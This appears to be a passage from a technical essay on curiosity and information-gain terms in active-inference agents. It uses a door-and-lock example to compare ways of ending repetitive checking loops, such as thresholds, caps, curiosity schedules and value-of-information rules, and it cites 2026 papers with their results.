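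*Active Inference for Slow and Fast Interaction Loops in Holographic-Type Communication* (2026) leaves out the epistemic term because users would have to wait while the system explored. That is reasonable for a system that can learn from events that happen anyway. The door agent learns about the lock only by checking or pushing, so without the epistemic term, an open-loop planner would never make even the one clearly useful check.

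### Confidence thresholds

A threshold removes checking from an agent's options once the agent is sure enough. In *Dynamic Task Allocation with Dialogue* (2026), agents dividing tasks speak only while the entropy of their belief about the allocation is at least a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its maximum. For the door, the maximum entropy is 0.693 nats. With $\varepsilon=0.5$ the agent would stop checking at a lead of one, with 0.1 at a lead of two, and with 0.05 at a lead of three.

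A confidence threshold ends the checking even if checks are free, but the right level depends on the stakes, and small differences matter. In a single game of the Tiger problem, an agent with a 99% threshold stops listening at the best point, while at 95% it opens a door too soon and at 99.5% it listens too long.

The agent can't reach some confidence thresholds. If a lock has a 5% chance of switching at each step, the agent's confidence never exceeds about 99.3%, so a threshold of 99.5% would keep it checking forever. A broken sensor that gives random readings also keeps it checking, because its belief stays at 50:50, far below any threshold, even though another reading would add no information.

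*Stop or Clarify?* (2026), a paper on automated fact-checking, makes the more general point that two cases can be equally uncertain even when another round of clarification would help only one of them. Its system estimates the benefit of clarifying separately from the uncertainty, using the results of similar past clarifications. For the broken sensor, that estimate would soon show that checking doesn't help.

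### Caps on repeats

A cap on the number of checks ends the loop whatever its cause, because it doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs or its estimate of the gain from checking. It also adds few errors when the sensor is good. Suppose the sensor is right 90% of the time and the agent stops at a lead of two or after three checks, whichever comes first. The first two readings disagree 18% of the time, and the agent then has to act on a lead of one after the third. Its overall error rate is 2.8%, compared with 1.2% without the cap. With a 70% sensor, however, the same cap would leave an error rate of 22%.

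The cap also has to cover the whole task, because if it limits only consecutive checks, an agent with a one-step horizon can step away from the door, come back and start checking again. If the lock sometimes opens by itself and there is no key, even a well-chosen cap can stop the agent just before a check would have found the lock open.

*Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) tested a related cap on AI agents, limiting calls to a module that separates uncertainty about what the user wants from uncertainty about the world. Average success rose from 18.4% to 29.4% as the limit increased to 16 calls, then fell slightly at higher limits. The paper suggests that, once the main uncertainty is gone, further calls add redundant or barely relevant evidence. If so, extra checks can make these agents' decisions worse as well as slower, though they can't worsen the decisions of an agent that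 updates exactly by Bayes' rule.

*CATWAY* (2026), a method for robots that receive unclear instructions, allows only one round of clarification. It assumes that the first reply resolves the ambiguity, so a second question would be pointless. That assumption doesn't hold for a noisy lock sensor, because one reading may leave the agent unsure whether the door is locked.

None of these limits gives the agent a reason to fetch the key. An agent with a one-step horizon may leave the lock and then wander, so it also needs a longer horizon or an intermediate goal.

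### How much curiosity is enough

Instead of restricting checks, a designer can put a weight on information gain, called the curiosity coefficient. Written $\kappa$ here, it makes the agent choose the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$\kappa\,I_a-\mathbb{E}[h(o)],$$

where $h(o)$ is the agent's estimate of how far an outcome falls short of what it wants. Only the ratio between the two terms matters, so raising $\kappa$ has the same effect as weakening the preferences. Kandemir and Çelikok put the weight on reward instead, and Wei scales the preferences.

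Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity is Knowledge*, prove in a paper from February that one condition on this coefficient helps with both learning and performance. The condition, which they call sufficient curiosity, is

$$\kappa_t\ge\min_a\frac{\mathbb{E}[h_t(o)]}{I_a}.$$

It ensures that, for at least one action, the weighted information gain is no smaller than the expected shortfall. The first theorem covers an agent that has to identify the true hypothesis from a discrete set. It assumes that the agent's initial uncertainty $H_0$ is finite. It also assumes that outcomes would on average be worse by at least $A>0$ if the wrong hypotheses were true. The expected probability on wrong hypotheses then falls to $\epsilon$ within

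$$T\ge\frac{\kappa_{\max}H_0}{A\,\epsilon}$$

steps. (The proof shows that this happens at some step up to $T$, not necessarily at $T$ itself.)

The second theorem is about optimising an unknown smooth function, which the agent models as a Gaussian process. With high probability, the total regret after $T$ steps is at most

$$\kappa_{\max}\rho_T+L\left(\sqrt{\zeta_T}+\sqrt{2/\pi}\right)\sqrt{C\,T\rho_T}+\sum_{t=1}^{T}B_t.$$

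$\rho_T$ is the most information $T$ observations could provide, $L$ bounds how sharply regret changes with the outcome, and $B_t$ bounds the error in the agent's estimate of regret. $C$ depends on the noise and $\zeta_T$ on the required confidence. "Bounded regret" here means that regret stays below a ceiling that grows with the number of steps. The ceiling also rises with $\kappa_{\max}$, the largest curiosity coefficient the agent uses, so excess curiosity weakens the guarantee.

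In simulations, Li and colleagues found that too little curiosity prevented consistent learning and too much led to needless exploration. They tried curiosity coefficients from 0.3 to 6 on a one-dimensional optimisation problem. Among the coefficients that were large enough, the smaller ones gave the lowest regret. When they monitored a chemical plume, they needed a larger coefficient if the measurements were more weakly linked to the unknown quantities, but too large a coefficient made the estimates worse.

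The learning theorem gives no useful guarantee for the lock sensor. Checking carries the same penalty whether the door is locked or unlocked, so $A$ is zero and the number of steps the theorem requires is infinite. The agent still learns from its readings by Bayes' rule, but for reasons the theorem doesn't cover.

The curiosity condition protects against learning too little, but at the door it would keep the agent checking. If a check costs 0.01, the agent needs a coefficient of only 0.027 before the first check, but 0.48, 4.2 and 37 after two, three and four "locked" readings, because the information gain in the denominator keeps shrinking. If the walk to the key had any cost, an agent that met the condition at every step would never fetch the key, since the key provides no information to offset that cost.

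*Curiosity is Knowledge* also gives conflicting advice for this case. It suggests raising curiosity when the expected information gain is small, and lowering it as the agent becomes more confident. After three "locked" readings, both conditions hold, but the gain is small because the agent is confident, so lowering curiosity is the right choice. The paper acknowledges that its guarantees may be conservative and can degrade when the state is only partially observable or changes over time.

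### A schedule for lowering curiosity

In a companion paper, the same group turns the second suggestion into a rule. Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *Pragmatic Curiosity*, compute the coefficient as the product of two parts. The first estimates how much curiosity information needs to compete with the expected shortfall. It takes the ratio of shortfall to information gain for each informative action, then picks a chosen quantile of those ratios. The second part reduces curiosity as uncertainty falls:

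$$k\,\frac{U_t-U^*}{U_0-U^*},$$

kept between 0 and $k$. $U_0$ is the initial uncertainty, $U_t$ the present uncertainty, and $U^*$ the floor below which it can't fall. The designer chooses $k$.

At the door, if the check is the only informative action and $U^*$ is zero, the first part is $c/I$. Multiplying the whole coefficient by the information gain $I$ cancels the gain, so the credit for a check is

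$$k\,c\,\frac{U_t}{U_0}.$$

The agent should check again only if this exceeds $c$, so $c$ cancels too. With $k=4$, the credit is $1.9c$ after one "locked" reading and $0.38c$ after two, so the agent stops at a lead of two whatever the value of $c$. With $k=1$, the credit never exceeds $c$. The schedule therefore stops the needless checks, but it doesn't account for the fact that a check may be worth repeating when $c$ is low but not when it is high.

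It also doesn't end a loop of checks that carry no penalty. Li and colleagues never let the coefficient fall below 0.001 in their monitoring experiments. Any positive coefficient gives such a check a slight advantage over an action with no benefit, so the agent would keep checking if nothing else scored higher.

Setting $U^*$ correctly matters when the lock can change. If the chance of switching is 5% per step, the agent still has about 0.039 nats of uncertainty just after the latest in a long run of agreeing readings. About 6% of the initial curiosity pressure would then remain if $U^*$ were zero, and none if $U^*$ were 0.039 nats. If the designer sets $U^*$ too high, the agent stops being curious while it could still learn something useful.

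Li and colleagues tested the schedule in three simulated monitoring tasks. A sensor takes eight measurements of a chemical plume, and the agent then decides where to send a response team or which leaks to repair. The figures are the expected loss from the best available decision, averaged over the eight measurements, so lower is better:

| Task | Schedule | Fixed coefficient of 5 | Only decision-relevant information | Only information gain |
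|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a source when the initial belief is misleading | 0.0072 | 0.0133 | 0.0118 | 0.0133 |
| Send a team when errors cost more in some places | 0.0360 | 0.0432 | 0.0357 | 0.0432 |
| Choose two of six suspected leaks to repair | 16.4 | 14.9 | 15.6 | 24.5 |

The schedule clearly did best in the first task. In the second, it was about level with the method that values only decision-relevant information. In the third, that method and the fixed coefficient had slightly lower average losses than the schedule, but over 20 runs the differences could easily be due to chance.

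The schedule still needs tuning. Li and colleagues used $k=1$ for the first two tasks and $k=4$ for the third, and in the first task a poor choice of $k$ raised the loss by up to 68%. But 12 of the 27 settings they tried were within 5% of the best setting for the task, while only the best fixed coefficient in each task came that close.

These experiments show that the schedule can improve where an agent looks, but they don't test when it stops. Every run used all eight measurements, and the sensor never measured the same place twice. Li and colleagues also used the schedule to search for active drug molecules. It found an average of 9.75 new structural families, compared with 2.00 for a method that ignored information gain. The agent earned little credit for finding more of what it had already covered, which helped prevent repetition.

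### Rewarding only information that could change a decision

A more direct remedy is to give a check no credit unless it could improve a later choice. Let $L(b)$ be the expected loss from the best action at belief $b$. According to *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents*, an agent that can ask at most once before acting should ask only if

$$L(b)-\mathbb{E}_{q(o)}\big[L(b_o)\big]>w\,c.$$

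The left side is the value of information. With penalties of 1 for the walk and the failed push, this value falls from 0.4 for the first check to zero for the second, so the rule ends the checking after one reading, even if checks carry no penalty. The rule also works if the lock can change, as long as the key is worth fetching whatever the next reading is.

But looking only one check ahead can end the checking too soon. If each check adds a penalty of 0.01, the best policy is to keep checking until the lead reaches two, which gives an average total penalty of 0.54. An agent that looks one check ahead stops after one reading, because a single further check can't change its decision, even though several together could. Its average total penalty is 0.61. The misleading initial belief in the plume task creates a similar difficulty, and the schedule did much better on that task than the method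 that assigned value only to decision-relevant information.

The extra computation comes from solving the decision problem again for every possible reading. The first plume task has 1,600 hypotheses and 25 places to send the team. To calculate information gain, the agent updates the probabilities of all 1,600 hypotheses for each possible reading and computes their entropy. To calculate the value for the decision, it must also calculate the expected loss at each of the 25 places, which takes 40,000 multiplications per reading. It repeats this for up to 400 sensor locations. Looking several checks ahead multiplies the work again, as in closed-loop planning.

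Approximations reduce the computation needed to decide whether to ask. *CATWAY* uses the average loss from decisions made after a question in 141 calibration cases. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses one minus the probability of the agent's leading hypothesis to estimate how likely a user is to correct the agent if it acts now. This is faster than simulating the user many times, but an overconfident agent will expect too few corrections and ask too few questions.

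Li and colleagues' schedule adds decision value to weighted information gain. This helps when decision value is calculated only one measurement ahead, but at a lead of two the door agent would still be rewarded somewhat for a check that can't change its next move. A closed-loop planner can drop the information bonus.

### Separate phases for exploring and acting

A designer can also let the agent explore first and pursue its goal afterwards. The second phase has no information bonus to keep the agent at the lock. But deciding when to switch is difficult and again requires a threshold or a fixed number of checks.

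If the lock can change, the agent may also go back to exploring. Suppose it leaves the door 99.3% sure of the lock's state and resumes exploring whenever its confidence falls below 95%. If the lock has a 5% chance of switching at each step, the agent's confidence drops to 94.4% after one step, so it turns round before it reaches the key. With a threshold of 80%, its confidence would stay high enough for four steps, which is enough for a three-step trip.

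Li and colleagues compared a single score with four methods that alternate between learning a user's preferences and optimising the design of a power grid. The single score reached the best final result on average, but one alternating method made faster progress early on, which would make it preferable if the designer might have to stop at any time. The task had no repeated check to get stuck on, so the results don't show which approach better prevents loops.

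### Rewards for certainty

Another possibility is to penalise the agent for the entropy of its belief instead of rewarding it for information gain. This makes a difference only over several steps, and the result depends on how long the task takes.

Suppose the agent receives a penalty equal to its entropy after every step until it gets through the door, and fetching the key takes three steps. At a lead of two, fetching the key immediately gives a total penalty of 3 × 0.066 = 0.198 nats. Checking first takes four steps but lowers the average entropy to 0.045, for a total of 0.180, so the agent checks. At a lead of three, the total is 0.031 for fetching the key immediately and 0.032 for checking first. The agent therefore fetches the key, and the loop ends because an extra step with the remaining entropy adds more penalty than the check removes.

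A longer walk makes checking more attractive because the agent stays uncertain for more steps. If the key took ten steps to fetch, another check would be better, by the same comparison, until the lead reached nine. If the penalty lasted for a fixed time regardless of when the agent got through, delay would add nothing to the total, so each check would lower the expected penalty and the loop would return.

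### Remedies for each cause

Some remedies remove the reason for a loop, while others only limit how long it lasts:

| Cause of the loop | What removes the cause | What only limits the checking |
|---|---|---|
| Checks are free and no other action scores higher | A cost per check, or credit only for decision-relevant information | A threshold or a cap |
| The planning horizon ends before the open door | A longer horizon or intermediate goals | A cost per check, a threshold or a cap; a cost per unit of time doesn't help |
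| Success counts once and delay is free | A price on time or a cost per check | A threshold or a cap |
| Preferences are too weak compared with information | Stronger preferences or a lower curiosity coefficient | A schedule that lowers curiosity, or a cap |
| The planner counts the same information several times | Closed-loop planning or joint counting | Replanning after each reading, or a cap |
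| A closed-loop planner gets an extra bonus for information | Dropping the bonus | A schedule that lowers curiosity |
| The lock can change, but the key works either way | Credit only for decision-relevant information | A schedule with the right floor, or a cap |
| The agent wrongly distrusts its sensor or thinks the lock changes | Learning the sensor's accuracy or the rate of change | A cap |
| The agent forgets earlier readings | A reliable record of the readings | A cap |
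| The program rewards prediction error | Using information gain instead | A cap |
| New observations keep providing irrelevant novelty | Credit only for decision-relevant information | A schedule that lowers curiosity, or a cap |
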